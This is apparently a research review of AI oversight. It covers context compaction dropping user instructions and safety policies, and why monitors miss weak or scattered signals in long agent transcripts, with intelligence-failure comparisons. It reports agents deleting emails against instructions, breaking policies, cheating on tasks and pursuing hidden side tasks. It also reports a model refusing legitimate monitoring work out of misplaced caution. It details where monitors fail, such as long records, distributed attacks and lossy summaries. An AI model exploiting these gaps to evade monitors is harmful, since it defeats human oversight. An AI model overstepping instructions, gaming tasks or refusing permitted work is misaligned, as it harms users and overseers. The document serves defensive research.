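In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told an AI agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and had then watched it delete her inbox. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation, asking an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but telling it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

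The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37 per cent) and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 per cent). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions show that an agent can also ignore an instruction in its context. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message, so they are less informative than 100 independent trials.

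For a larger test, the researchers wrote 15 "side constraints", instructions that limit how an agent does a task without changing its goal. An example would be a request to see every email draft before the agent sends it. They used 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens in each of three settings: ordinary chat, tool use and long research tasks. They added each instruction to the first user message of each history, which gave 750 test instances per setting for most of the compaction methods. Another model then judged whether the instruction was still present after compaction.

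On average, only 17 per cent of the instructions survived, but results varied widely. Two methods that involve no written summary, one of which keeps only the last five turns, lost almost every instruction. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98 per cent in its best result and 6.7 per cent in its worst.

Instructions were much more likely to survive summarization when the history was short. In the tool-use setting, about 90 per cent survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long. As the histories grew to ten times that size, the summaries stayed roughly the same length, which left less room for each line. In most settings, an instruction was also more likely to survive if it came late in the history, close to the request for a summary. Both findings suggest that step 31 of the migration is less likely to survive, because it comes early in a much longer history.

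With one summariser, marking the instruction as important raised its survival rate from 9 to 22 per cent in the tool-use setting. Telling the summariser to look for such constraints also helped, but fewer than 40 per cent survived in the chat setting. Real instructions fared little better than invented ones. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of the 126 constraints found in bug reports and feature requests that coding agents had worked on.

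Keeping a separate list of side constraints worked much better. A small model read each of the user's messages and added any constraints it found to the list, which the software attached to the summary. The list captured between 90 and 95 per cent of the constraints, depending on the setting. The researchers also used questions with two possible answers to test whether a model would follow each constraint. With the list, compliance rose from about 54 per cent, close to chance, to between 93 and 96 per cent.

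The small model looked for a kind of text that somebody had described in advance, so it did not have to predict which instructions would matter, and nothing rewrote its list afterwards. In these respects the method resembles an indicator list joined to a chronology. But the small model's job was easier than a monitor's, because it read only the user's messages, and people usually state their instructions fairly plainly, whereas nothing in the migration labels the settings file as a possible sign of trouble.

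### What to build and how to work

Stronger models also lose instructions when they summarize. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs that took hours, including rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. The first message set three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write your own implementation. Although the summary prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints, the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

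Some of the increase comes from summarising summaries. But models that compact often also make up more of the averages for later summaries, and they seem to include the models that drop the most rules. The increase may therefore overstate how quickly a single run loses rules.

The researchers also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. One model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and a second model judged whether the next summary preserved them. It found that the summaries kept 81 per cent, while another judge put the figure at about 75 per cent. The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions on what to build, compared with 35.9 per cent of those on how to work and 36.8 per cent of those on what to leave alone.

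The gap between 81 per cent and the 17 per cent that Wang and colleagues found is partly due to which instructions each study counted. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions described features to build, a kind of instruction that Wang and colleagues excluded as part of the task's goal. About 64 per cent of the instructions on how to work and what to avoid survived in the real sessions. Differences in the models probably explain some of the remaining gap. The real instructions also belonged to the conversations around them, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted theirs into text on other subjects.

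Salle and colleagues found that the loss often did not show up in task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted the history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, did worse at reproducing research papers when compaction came early, but its scores on rebuilding programs hardly changed.

An agent that forgets part of what it was building can often recover by rereading its own files, but it will not learn from them that the user wanted it to stay off the internet. If the tests only check whether the finished program works, a program built with forbidden help can score as well as one built without it. A company that chooses a summariser by such scores could easily pick one that reliably drops the user's rules.

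Keeping the full history did not solve this either. In one version of the experiment, the software saved the complete history to a file and told the agent where to find it, but scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores cannot show whether the file helped agents follow the rules, but they suggest that access to a complete record is of little benefit to an agent by itself.

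The study also does not show that forgetting the rules made agents cheat. Cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why it started. Cheating could even have caused the omissions, if an agent already breaking a rule is less likely to repeat it in its summary.

A monitor's summary can hide its losses in a similar way, just as a summary without a weak signal could satisfy Anthropic's raters.

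### When the missing line is a safety rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents did after a summary had dropped a rule. In each scenario, the agent received a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then did routine work until it received a request that would break the policy. The study ran each combination of nine policies and seven models three times, for 189 episodes per condition. Ordinary code checked the agent's action, for instance by looking at the recipient's address, so the main result did not depend on another model's opinion.

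Agents never broke a policy that was still in their full history. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of episodes, compared with 47 per cent when they had received no policy. The rate after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Chen edited the summaries to test whether the missing policy caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the policy 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put it back. It also never broke the policy when given an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the history was not the cause.

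Chen also gave each of three models summaries that the others had written. With GLM-5.1's summaries, agents broke the policies 7 to 13 per cent of the time, whichever model was acting. With DeepSeek's summaries, agents broke them 33 to 93 per cent of the time, and GLM-5.1 itself broke them 53 per cent of the time. Each figure comes from only 15 episodes, but the differences are large. They suggest that a company can't make up for a poor summariser by having a better model read its summaries, which matters for monitoring if the cheapest model writes the record.

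Compaction also raised violations much more for company policies, such as a spending limit (50 percentage points), than for basic safety rules that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number (6 points). Similarly, a monitor can recognize without a reminder that deleting a live customer database is serious, but it can recognize that a second access key is odd only if the record shows that the first key works and that this company's agents normally use only one. The monitor depends most on the record for this kind of evidence, which may also be the easiest to leave out.

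These results come from deliberately short summaries. When Chen varied the word limit, 88 per cent of summaries kept the policy at 300 words, but only 23 per cent did at 15 words. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78 per cent after four rounds. A company could avoid the worst of these effects by allowing longer summaries and compacting less often.

Copying the policy word for word into a protected part of the context eliminated the violations and used about 47 tokens. It did not make the agents overcautious, since they still completed 99 per cent of the permitted actions in a separate test. But the method requires a rule that somebody can quote. Chen excludes constraints that are only implied, and most weak signals are closer to those.

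### Differences between summaries of the same text

Whether a detail survives also depends on chance. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), four open models summarised the same text ten times with the same instructions. The summaries varied in length and content, generally more so for longer texts. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between gpt-oss-120b's summaries fell from 0.83 for texts of 4,000 tokens to 0.62 for texts of 96,000. This measure also reflects wording and length, so it doesn't show how many facts each summary lost.

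The models also summarised texts of about 98,000 tokens in some 3,000 tokens, or 3 per cent, and asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one barely changed the length. Step 31 might therefore appear in one summary of the migration and not in another by the same model. A company could produce several summaries and keep every detail that any of them mentions. This would probably recover some weak signals, but it would multiply the cost and still miss any details that the model always leaves out.

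Summaries can also add things that never happened. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 44 runs in which an agent failed its task. In one, the summary recorded an amount of $531 that did not match the transaction data, and the agent used it in its final total. In another, the summary added an instruction to report a transaction, so the agent gave an answer when the task required none. Such a mistake in a monitor's summary could make an honest agent look guilty, or supply an excuse that the agent never gave.

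Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software make such changes visible by recording which rules and identifiers each compaction keeps and drops, along with a pointer to the full transcript. They also suggest that constraints are lost because the history is rewritten, not because it is shortened. Their evidence includes an experiment in which agents solved as many coding problems with placeholders for old tool results as they did with summaries. This is weak support, because success at coding does not show that rules survived. Salle and colleagues point out that both methods in that experiment left the original task prompt in place. Keeping only the last five turns also involves no rewriting, yet it lost nearly every instruction in tests by Wang and colleagues.

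### From an agent's summary to a monitor's

All of these summaries were meant to help an agent continue its own work, so they favour goals, files and next steps. A company can tell a monitor's summariser to look for signs of trouble instead, and that summariser would probably keep the disabled test at step 78 more often than the agent would. The figures of 17 and 81 per cent therefore cannot be used to estimate what monitors lose.

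Still, the instructions in these experiments should have been easier to recognise than weak signals. "Do not delete anything yet" is obviously relevant to what the agent does next, while opening a settings file only becomes so in light of other steps. A summariser that drops such an instruction cannot be relied on to keep a weak signal, although a good prompt for monitoring may narrow the difference.

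Few researchers have tested monitors directly on both summaries and original text. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) comes closest. METR gave agents an ordinary task and a secret side task, and had other models judge from the transcript whether the agent was doing anything it had not been assigned. Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag 5 per cent of innocent runs. Monitors caught an average of 52 per cent of the runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task when they could not see its written reasoning, and 80 per cent when they could see all of it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had only summaries of the reasoning, and these raised the rate from 72 to 78 per cent.

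The full reasoning thus eliminated 58 per cent of the misses for GPT-5, while the summaries eliminated 21 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The loss of useful evidence in summarising could explain this difference, but METR warns that the results are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of runs. One agent may also have revealed more in its reasoning than the other. A cleaner test would give the same monitors one agent's reasoning both in full and in summary.

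METR's transcripts also include a case where monitors left a detail out of their reports. In one run, an agent put the same odd phrase into a notes file twice and searched the file to check that it was there. Two versions of the GPT-5 monitor read the transcript without the agent's reasoning. Their reviews mentioned note-taking in general but not the repeated checks, and neither flagged the run. METR thought a person would probably have found the behaviour suspicious. Someone who had only the reviews would have learned little more than that the agent kept notes.

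METR found that monitors more often noticed an unrelated action but did not consider it suspicious enough. For example, GPT-4o saw an agent run a program that scans for security weaknesses and decided this could be part of the assigned task. A chronology would be most useful in cases like this.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested an even shorter account of a run, the agent's final reply to the user. He built a simulated support desk and planted a single fault in runs that had been correct. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. A model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching clean runs equally often because the text it saw was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these four kinds and none of 100 clean runs.

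The support desk was a simple environment, so the perfect score is weak evidence about long coding sessions. The comparison with clean runs is more broadly useful. If a monitor reads only summaries, researchers should check how often it flags the summaries of matching runs in which nothing went wrong. Otherwise, a monitor that flags too readily could seem to have detected a problem when the summary contained no evidence of one.

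A monitor that reads every step may still judge a step too early. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested monitors that looked for errors in written reasoning. They missed 42 per cent of the errors when they judged each step as it arrived, compared with 38 per cent when they read the whole argument. They identified the error's exact location in 20 per cent of cases when judging step by step, compared with 26 per cent when reading the whole. The gap is small, and the paper cautions that the step-by-step test does not isolate the effect of withholding the conclusion. Delaying judgement could matter more for monitors of agents, because the relevance of a weak signal may depend on later steps, whereas a faulty inference can often be checked against earlier ones.

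Hindsight from one run can help researchers improve summaries in the next. *AgentEHR* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with patients' medical records, includes a prompt for this. A model receives the correct answer, the original record and the summary, and identifies important information that the summary lost, such as a subtle trend in laboratory results. It then writes general rules for later summaries, for example to keep the exact value of an abnormal reading. A company could do the same with its past incidents.

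### Hamas's radios

Intelligence services also judge relevance when they choose which sources to follow. On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, crossed into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

Later that month, Ronen Bergman, Mark Mazzetti and Maria Abi-Habib reported in *The New York Times* that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios about a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort. On the night before the attack, the head of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, was trying to work out whether unusual activity in Gaza was just another exercise. According to the newspaper, officials might have judged the activity differently if they had been listening to the radios.

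Even dull radio traffic from fighters shows analysts what an ordinary exercise sounds like, which they needed to know that night. The decision to stop may have seemed sensible because the traffic is presumably dull most of the time and trained listeners are scarce. A unit that judges each month's recordings by whether they contain anything important will tend to miss their use as examples of ordinary traffic.

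It is hard to say whether the radios would have revealed the attack. Hamas reportedly told many of its fighters about the operation only hours beforehand, so there may have been little to hear until then. The newspaper's account also came from interviews after the disaster, when the radios looked important. If Unit 8200 had kept recording without assigning anyone to listen, analysts could at least have searched the recordings once other signs worried them.

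The official inquiries put more weight on evidence that Israel had collected and dismissed. The military published its main findings in February 2025, and the Shin Bet summarized its own the following week. The military found that its leaders had believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. According to the Associated Press, the worst case they had considered was a ground attack through up to eight points on the border, while Hamas had more than 60 routes.

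Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall". The Shin Bet's inquiry found that the service had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated it as a threat to prepare for. Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in *The New York Times* in November 2023 that, three months before the attack, a Unit 8200 analyst had warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

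Another sign came during the final night, when dozens of Hamas fighters activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work on Israeli networks. Officials discussed this, and the Shin Bet sent out an alert in the early hours. But fighters had activated such cards before without attacking, and the authorities took only limited precautions.

The radios are the only clear example of evidence lost because someone judged it irrelevant at the time. The plan, the analyst's warning and the SIM cards all reached people who could have acted on them.

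## Whether a monitor can find a weak signal in a complete record

A full log includes step 31 of the migration, where the agent opened the settings file. But a monitor that reads the whole log can still overlook that step, and longer logs make this more likely.

Researchers had seen this problem in simpler settings. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave language models easy tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, so that only the length of the input made them harder. Performance fell as the input grew, often unevenly.

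### Harmless text around a harmful action

Martin and Roger measured the effect on monitors in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026). They gave transcripts of coding agents to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked whether the agent had done anything harmful. They told the models to be suspicious but balanced, and listed kinds of harm, such as sabotage, deception and weakened security. These instructions resembled the ones Anthropic uses to monitor agents after the fact.

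For the obvious cases of harm, the researchers took an ordinary session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and altered one command so that it also sent the user's data to an outside address, or downloaded and ran a script. The subtler cases came from MonitorBench, an existing test set, and involved an agent maliciously disabling a firewall. The researchers then lengthened the transcripts with harmless sessions but left the harmful part unchanged, so any fall in detection came from the added text.

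When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, the models missed the subtle actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. A miss rate can rise thirtyfold only if it starts at one in 30 or less, so the model with the largest increase must have caught nearly all the subtle actions in the original, shorter transcripts. A company could have learned almost nothing from that result about how the model would perform on long ones. Obvious actions also became much harder to find in long transcripts, and no model caught all of them.

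Detection was worst when the subtle action was in the middle of the record. For a model without extended reasoning (writing out its thinking before it answers), detection fell to 5 per cent when 500,000 harmless tokens came before the action and 100,000 came after it. Detection fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. In the migration, the agent creates the second access key after about 300,000 tokens, and about 195,000 more follow.

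A monitor can catch everything by flagging everything, so these figures depend on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions slightly for each model until it flagged fewer than 2 per cent of clean transcripts. Because the monitors answered only yes or no, and the researchers did not measure the false alarm rates precisely, one model may have been more prone to flag transcripts than another. Comparisons of the same model at different transcript lengths are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models.

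A false-alarm rate of two per cent is also high for daily use. A company with a million clean runs a year could get nearly 20,000 false alarms. OpenAI's internal monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on at most one conversation in 10,000. A monitor with a threshold that strict would probably miss more than the monitors in the experiment did.

### Reasoning, repeated checks, reminders and training

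More reasoning usually improved detection. However, Opus 4.6 did not use a larger reasoning budget when it had one, and a larger budget did not help GPT-5.4 detect the subtle actions that followed a long harmless stretch.

Martin and Roger also had the monitor read the transcript so far at several points during the run. Each action was then near the end of the text at one of the checks. More frequent checks caught more of the harmful actions. If a company checked the migration every 20 steps, the monitor would read 50,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 2.75 million tokens. That is five and a half times as much as a single reading at the end, but a small fraction of the 50 million needed to reread everything after each step.

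False alarms would add up too. If each of ten checks flags 2 per cent of clean runs, the company will investigate between 2 per cent of clean runs (if every check flags the same ones) and 20 per cent (if each check flags different ones).

Repeated checks work well for an action that looks harmful by itself, but they help less in the migration. At the check after step 40, the settings file is recent, but nothing yet makes it look suspicious because the second key doesn't exist. At the check after step 140, the key is recent, but step 31 is more than 270,000 tokens back.

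Another remedy was to insert a reminder after each of the agent's actions, telling the monitor to look for harmful ones. The researchers tried this because the models could recognise the obvious actions when the transcript stopped right after them. The reminders helped with obvious actions, but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. A reminder can probably restore a monitor's attention, but it doesn't explain why a particular firewall change is suspicious.

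Finally, Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older model, by training it further on examples of the task. Training on genuine transcripts with invented one-line attacks greatly improved its detection of very similar attacks, but made no statistically significant difference on the subtle cases. They also trained it on mock business records, such as a log of spending approvals with a policy on who needed approval for what. This helped slightly with the obvious attacks but made the model worse at detecting the subtle ones. They considered neither set of examples good enough for training a real monitor, though they thought better training could still help.

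### The untested case

Every harmful action in the study took up only a short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger suggested that attacks spread over a whole run could be even harder to detect, but left this to later work. The absence of such attacks is the study's most important limitation for deciding what to keep, because the migration contains no single stretch that a monitor should flag.

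Spreading the evidence over several steps makes a monitor more likely to notice some of it but less likely to notice all of it. Suppose that a monitor reading the full transcript has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each of the four odd steps, independently of the others. It will notice at least one of them 94 per cent of the time, but all four only 6 per cent of the time. It will notice two or more, the minimum it needs to make a connection, 69 per cent of the time. If the chance for each step falls to 20 per cent, it will notice two or more only 18 per cent of the time. Even then, it still has to recognise that the steps might be connected.

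The added text also came from unrelated sessions, unlike the rest of a real run. The other 196 steps of the migration, for example, concern the same database and keys. Related material could make the odd steps harder to spot, or it could help the monitor by showing what this agent normally does. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) is the closest test of whether monitors can find scattered evidence. In it, harmful tasks were split across separate user accounts, and standard monitors usually missed them because each transcript looked harmless on its own.

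### Tests on newer models

Later studies cover newer models but measure somewhat different skills. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real coding sessions in which the user eventually objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The monitors received only the record from before the objection, and had to identify the decision the agent should have asked the user about and cite evidence for it.

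Reviewers had marked the passages that supported the right answer. On average, three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) cited at least one of these passages 66.7 per cent of the time in the shortest third of the sessions and 42.2 per cent of the time in the longest third. A typical session in the longest third had only about 86,000 tokens, roughly a sixth as many as the migration.

Unlike Martin and Roger, Sun and colleagues compared different sessions, so the long ones may have contained harder decisions as well as more text. The people who marked the passages also already knew what the user had objected to. Even so, a fall of this size in real sessions suggests that newer models still have the problem.

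Sun and colleagues improved the hit rate by rearranging the record. They wrote software, with no language model in it, that grouped each session by task. Within each group, it listed the user's requests and the agent's actions and replies in their original order, with references to the source text. This raised the hit rate from 42.2 to 53 per cent in the longest third of the sessions. Across all the sessions, the rate rose by 3 to 12 percentage points for each of the eight models tested, although the best still reached only 61 per cent. Finding the right evidence was not always enough, since one model cited it more often with the new arrangement but described the decisions slightly less accurately.

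Models also disagree about where a run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), several models read 47 failed runs and ten successful ones and marked the step with the mistake. The two distinct models that agreed most often, GPT-5.5 and the older OpenAI model o3, chose the same step in 21 of the 57 runs. Three models from different lineages all chose the same step in only three runs.

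The judges also differed in how often they reported mistakes. GPT-5.5 reported no mistake in 11 of the failed runs. Judges based on GPT-6 did so in only one, but they also reported mistakes in eight of the ten successful runs. Some of those may have been real mistakes that the agent later corrected, but a company using such a judge as a monitor would still have to investigate most of its successful runs. Adding a second GPT-6 judge would not fix this, because the two in the study chose the same step in 52 of the 57 runs.

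### Two travellers in January 2000

People also overlook things in records they have kept. The 9/11 Commission (2004) described how the CIA followed two of the future hijackers and then lost track of them.

In late 1999, intercepted communications showed that several suspected terrorists were about to meet in Kuala Lumpur. The CIA identified one of them as Khalid al Mihdhar, tracked him to Malaysia in early January 2000 and learned that he had an American visa. On 8 January he and two companions flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost track of them. In early March, the CIA's Bangkok office reported that one of the companions, Nawaf al Hazmi, had flown on to Los Angeles on 15 January. Mihdhar had taken the same flight, but the report did not include him. The CIA did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist, and it told the FBI nothing about the visa or the flight.

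The cables stayed in the CIA's files, and officials went back to them more than once. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the March cable when it arrived, but none acted on it. The officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work.

In May 2001, when warnings of an attack were surging, a CIA official working at the FBI searched the agency's databases and reread the old cables with a colleague. The official, whom the Commission calls "John", concluded that "something bad was definitely up". The cables mentioned the visa and the flight to Los Angeles, but John was focused on Southeast Asia and did not try to find out whether any of the men were in the United States.

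That summer he asked an FBI analyst, "Mary", to go through the material again in her free time. She started on 24 July and found the cable about Mihdhar's visa the same day. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood its significance. The next day, the immigration service told her and a colleague that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on 4 July. The FBI then labelled the request to look for him "Routine", which allowed 30 days. It gave the request to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and who was still looking on 11 September.

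The two readers, in May and in August, read the same cables with different questions in mind. The case supports keeping the whole record, since Mary could not have made the connection if the CIA had thrown away a cable that seemed unimportant in March 2000. It also shows that a record can be kept for a long time before anyone reads it with the right question. The Commission thought that even a better search from late August would have needed luck as well as skill.

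### Flight 253

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The device caught fire but did not explode. Five weeks earlier, his father had gone to the American embassy in Abuja, worried that his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. American agencies also had reports about the plans of al Qaeda's branch in Yemen and a partly identified man whom they later believed to be Abdulmutallab.

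The White House review (2010) concluded that analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could have seen all of this before the attack. It described the information as "fragmentary and embedded in a large volume of other data". Congress had created the centre after 2001 to bring such fragments together, but neither the centre nor the CIA did so.

Staff who considered Abdulmutallab for a watchlist judged that the embassy's report did not meet the standard by itself. They might have decided differently if they had combined it with the other reports, but the centre usually processed the information it received without looking for more. As in the 200-step example, people applied a standard meant for deciding whether to act to one piece of evidence at a time.

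Unlike in the 2000 case, the father had supplied a name to search for, but the searches still failed. A misspelling of the name at first led the State Department to believe that Abdulmutallab had no valid visa. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) found that the consular officer could have searched by passport number or allowed for variant spellings, and that an office at the CIA had run a name search too narrow to find the key reports. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports because her computer profile was misconfigured.

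The committee listed 14 points of failure. Some cast doubt on the White House's view that information sharing was not to blame, since the CIA did not send out one key report until after the attack. Another failure was that analysts were focused on threats to Americans in Yemen. Two of the senators added that the counterterrorism centre relied on its analysts' memories to link reports across many databases, and that those analysts struggled to fit searches around their daily work.

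The committee also acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. Officials had often told it that these reports were among thousands, and that other threats had seemed more pressing.

### What gives a search its direction

Defenders of full logging can answer that software can search a long record, so nobody has to read all of it. Once an investigator has a definite suspicion, a search can return a few pages, few enough for a monitor to read well. Anthropic searched old transcripts for web addresses this way. Software could also have searched the CIA's cables far faster than Mary could in her free time, and a language model can try other spellings of a name without being told to.

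This is a good answer for investigations, but a search for warning signs has to start before anyone knows what has happened, so it needs a suspicion to prompt it. In 2001 that suspicion came from John, who was following an instinct and had no formal assignment to reopen the case. The many warnings that summer had led no one to the cables about Mihdhar, because most of them concerned threats overseas and gave few specifics.

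A monitor may fail to find the error in a complete record even when it is told that the run failed. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models the full records of 50 failed agent runs, with a median length of 286,000 tokens, and tools for searching them, and asked them to find the first error that mattered. The models tended to settle early on a plausible explanation and leave much of the record unread. On another set of logs, with a median length of 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 read only about 20,000 tokens of evidence before giving its first answer.

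The researchers then told the models to challenge their answers and look at evidence they had not yet examined. Over four rounds, this raised Opus 4.8's score on the 50 runs from 0.471 to 0.608, where 1 is perfect. Asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, both instructions raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so the benefit does not always come from the instruction to search further. On short records, where the models had already read nearly everything, further rounds often led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A monitor for ordinary runs would have a harder task than these judges, because it would not be told whether anything had gone wrong.

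Telling a monitor what to check can make a much larger difference. In *The Oversight Gap*, an assistant gave a customer a piece of personal information, and nine models had to decide whether that information had leaked from someone else's account. In the easiest version, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak without a false alarm, but the models averaged about 59 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. When told to check whether the value suited the field, they averaged 84 per cent.

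In both cases the models were given the evidence in a short text, so length cannot explain the failure. The newest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer ones would probably spot a blood type in an address unprompted, but they may still need help with oddities that depend on a company's own rules.

In a related test, six of the models received the customer's true details, which they could compare with what the assistant had said. They averaged 68 per cent with the details alone and 100 per cent when they also had an explicit rule for comparing the two. Similarly, storing an access policy next to the logs may help a company little unless it tells the monitor to compare them.

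An instruction of this kind works only for a check that somebody has thought of, but an odd event can also prompt a search that wasn't planned. When the agent in the migration makes a second key, the monitor can search the earlier steps for files that contain passwords or keys, to find where the agent learned how access to the database works. That search could return step 31 within seconds, probably along with a few ordinary matches.

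Suppose the monitor's chronology has 30 rows, and the monitor runs one search per row and reads 5,000 tokens of results from each search. It will read only a few pages at a time and 150,000 tokens in total, which is less than a third of the transcript. It will still miss a connection between two steps if neither seemed odd enough to get a row.

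## Whether a list written in advance catches what nobody foresaw

An indicator list gives a monitor something definite to look for. In a 2026 experiment, telling a model exactly what to check helped a great deal, but the researchers had prepared a check for every kind of trouble the experiment included.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, split the monitor's job between two models. The first reads the full transcript and fills in a ledger, a short structured list of the facts relevant to one check. The second reads only the ledger and scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour was, from 1 to 5.

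### The ledger experiment

The agent had to work out from a user's emails how much she owed each of her friends, and then pay them. The researchers started with transcripts in which an agent did this properly. They varied the order of its actions where the task allowed, and added harmless email and file searches to make the transcripts longer. Then they planted one of four kinds of violation. Depending on the kind, a monitor had to retrieve a fact from elsewhere in the transcript, keep track of who was who, add up events scattered through the run, or compare an action with a restriction the user had set to notice the violation.

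The transcripts fell into six length bands, the longest starting at 50,000 tokens, and the violation came near the beginning, the middle or the end. Each bad transcript had a clean twin that differed only in lacking the violation. The twins make possible a simple measure, which the researchers call the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = average score of the bad runs − average score of their clean twins

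The gap can be at most 4. A monitor that gives every run the same score has a gap of zero, even if that score is 5 and the monitor catches every violation.

For comparison, a single model read the whole transcript with general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this role, the gap between scores for bad and clean runs fell almost to zero in the longest transcripts. Past 30,000 tokens, monitors of this kind sometimes scored clean runs higher than bad ones, which the researchers call paranoia. With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5 kept a gap above 1.5 for most of the four kinds of violation, even in the longest transcripts.

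Length explains only part of the single model's trouble. As length increased, the gap between bad and clean runs shrank most for two kinds of task, retrieving a fact and adding up scattered events. On the other two kinds, the model separated bad runs from clean ones poorly at every length.

Yang and colleagues tested seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families. With the ledger, all seven improved at checking restrictions in the longest transcripts, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex kinds of violation. When Haiku 4.5 worked alone, it refused to evaluate 80 to 100 per cent of the transcripts about scattered events, depending on their length, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. With the ledger, the refusals stopped, because the researchers described the first model's job in neutral terms, as parsing a log.

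Neutral wording sometimes hid what the scattered events meant, so the second model saw a list of ordinary-looking actions and gave it a low score. This matters for weak signals because scattered events are the part of the experiment most like the database migration. They were also the only kind for which the second model had to work from facts alone. For the other three kinds, the first model ended its ledger with "pass" or "fail", and the researchers told the second model to trust the ledger. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for separating facts from judgement than it first appears.

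The two arrangements also used different questions. The single model looked for anything suspicious, while the first model of the pair had a prompt written for one named problem. In *The Oversight Gap*, models became much more accurate when told what to check, even without a ledger, so the specific question may account for much of the improvement here. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving a single model the full transcript and the specific question.

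A ledger also doesn't reduce the amount of reading, because the first model still reads the full record. If a company ran 20 checks on the migration, each with its own prompt, the first model would read 10 million tokens. At a dollar per million, that would cost $10, compared with 50 cents for one general reading. Putting all 20 checks in one prompt would be cheaper, but might bring back some of the confusion that the ledger removed.

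### Violations that nobody listed

Yang and colleagues told the first model to flag a deviation only if the agent had broken the specific check in its prompt. They also told it that an agent never deviates merely by looking at information available to it. That is a sensible way to reduce false alarms in a payments task, but in the migration it would stop the model from flagging step 31, where the agent opened the settings file. The single model had a similar instruction.

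Suppose the company writes a ledger prompt for new access keys. The ledger will record the second key at step 122, probably very reliably, but it will leave out the test that the agent switched off at step 78. If the agent makes no new key but sends the customer records to an outside address, the ledger will end in a pass. The second model, which sees only the ledger, will then give the run the lowest score.

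The researchers did not test the ledger on violations it was not designed for, although they could have done so by giving each transcript to the prompts they had written for the other kinds of violation. For example, a payment that breaks the user's restriction may still go to the right person, so a ledger about recipients should pass it. If the models followed their instructions, the gap in such a test would probably be close to zero. The single model with general instructions might well do better, at least on short transcripts, because its instructions allow it to notice anything.

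### Berlin, August 1961

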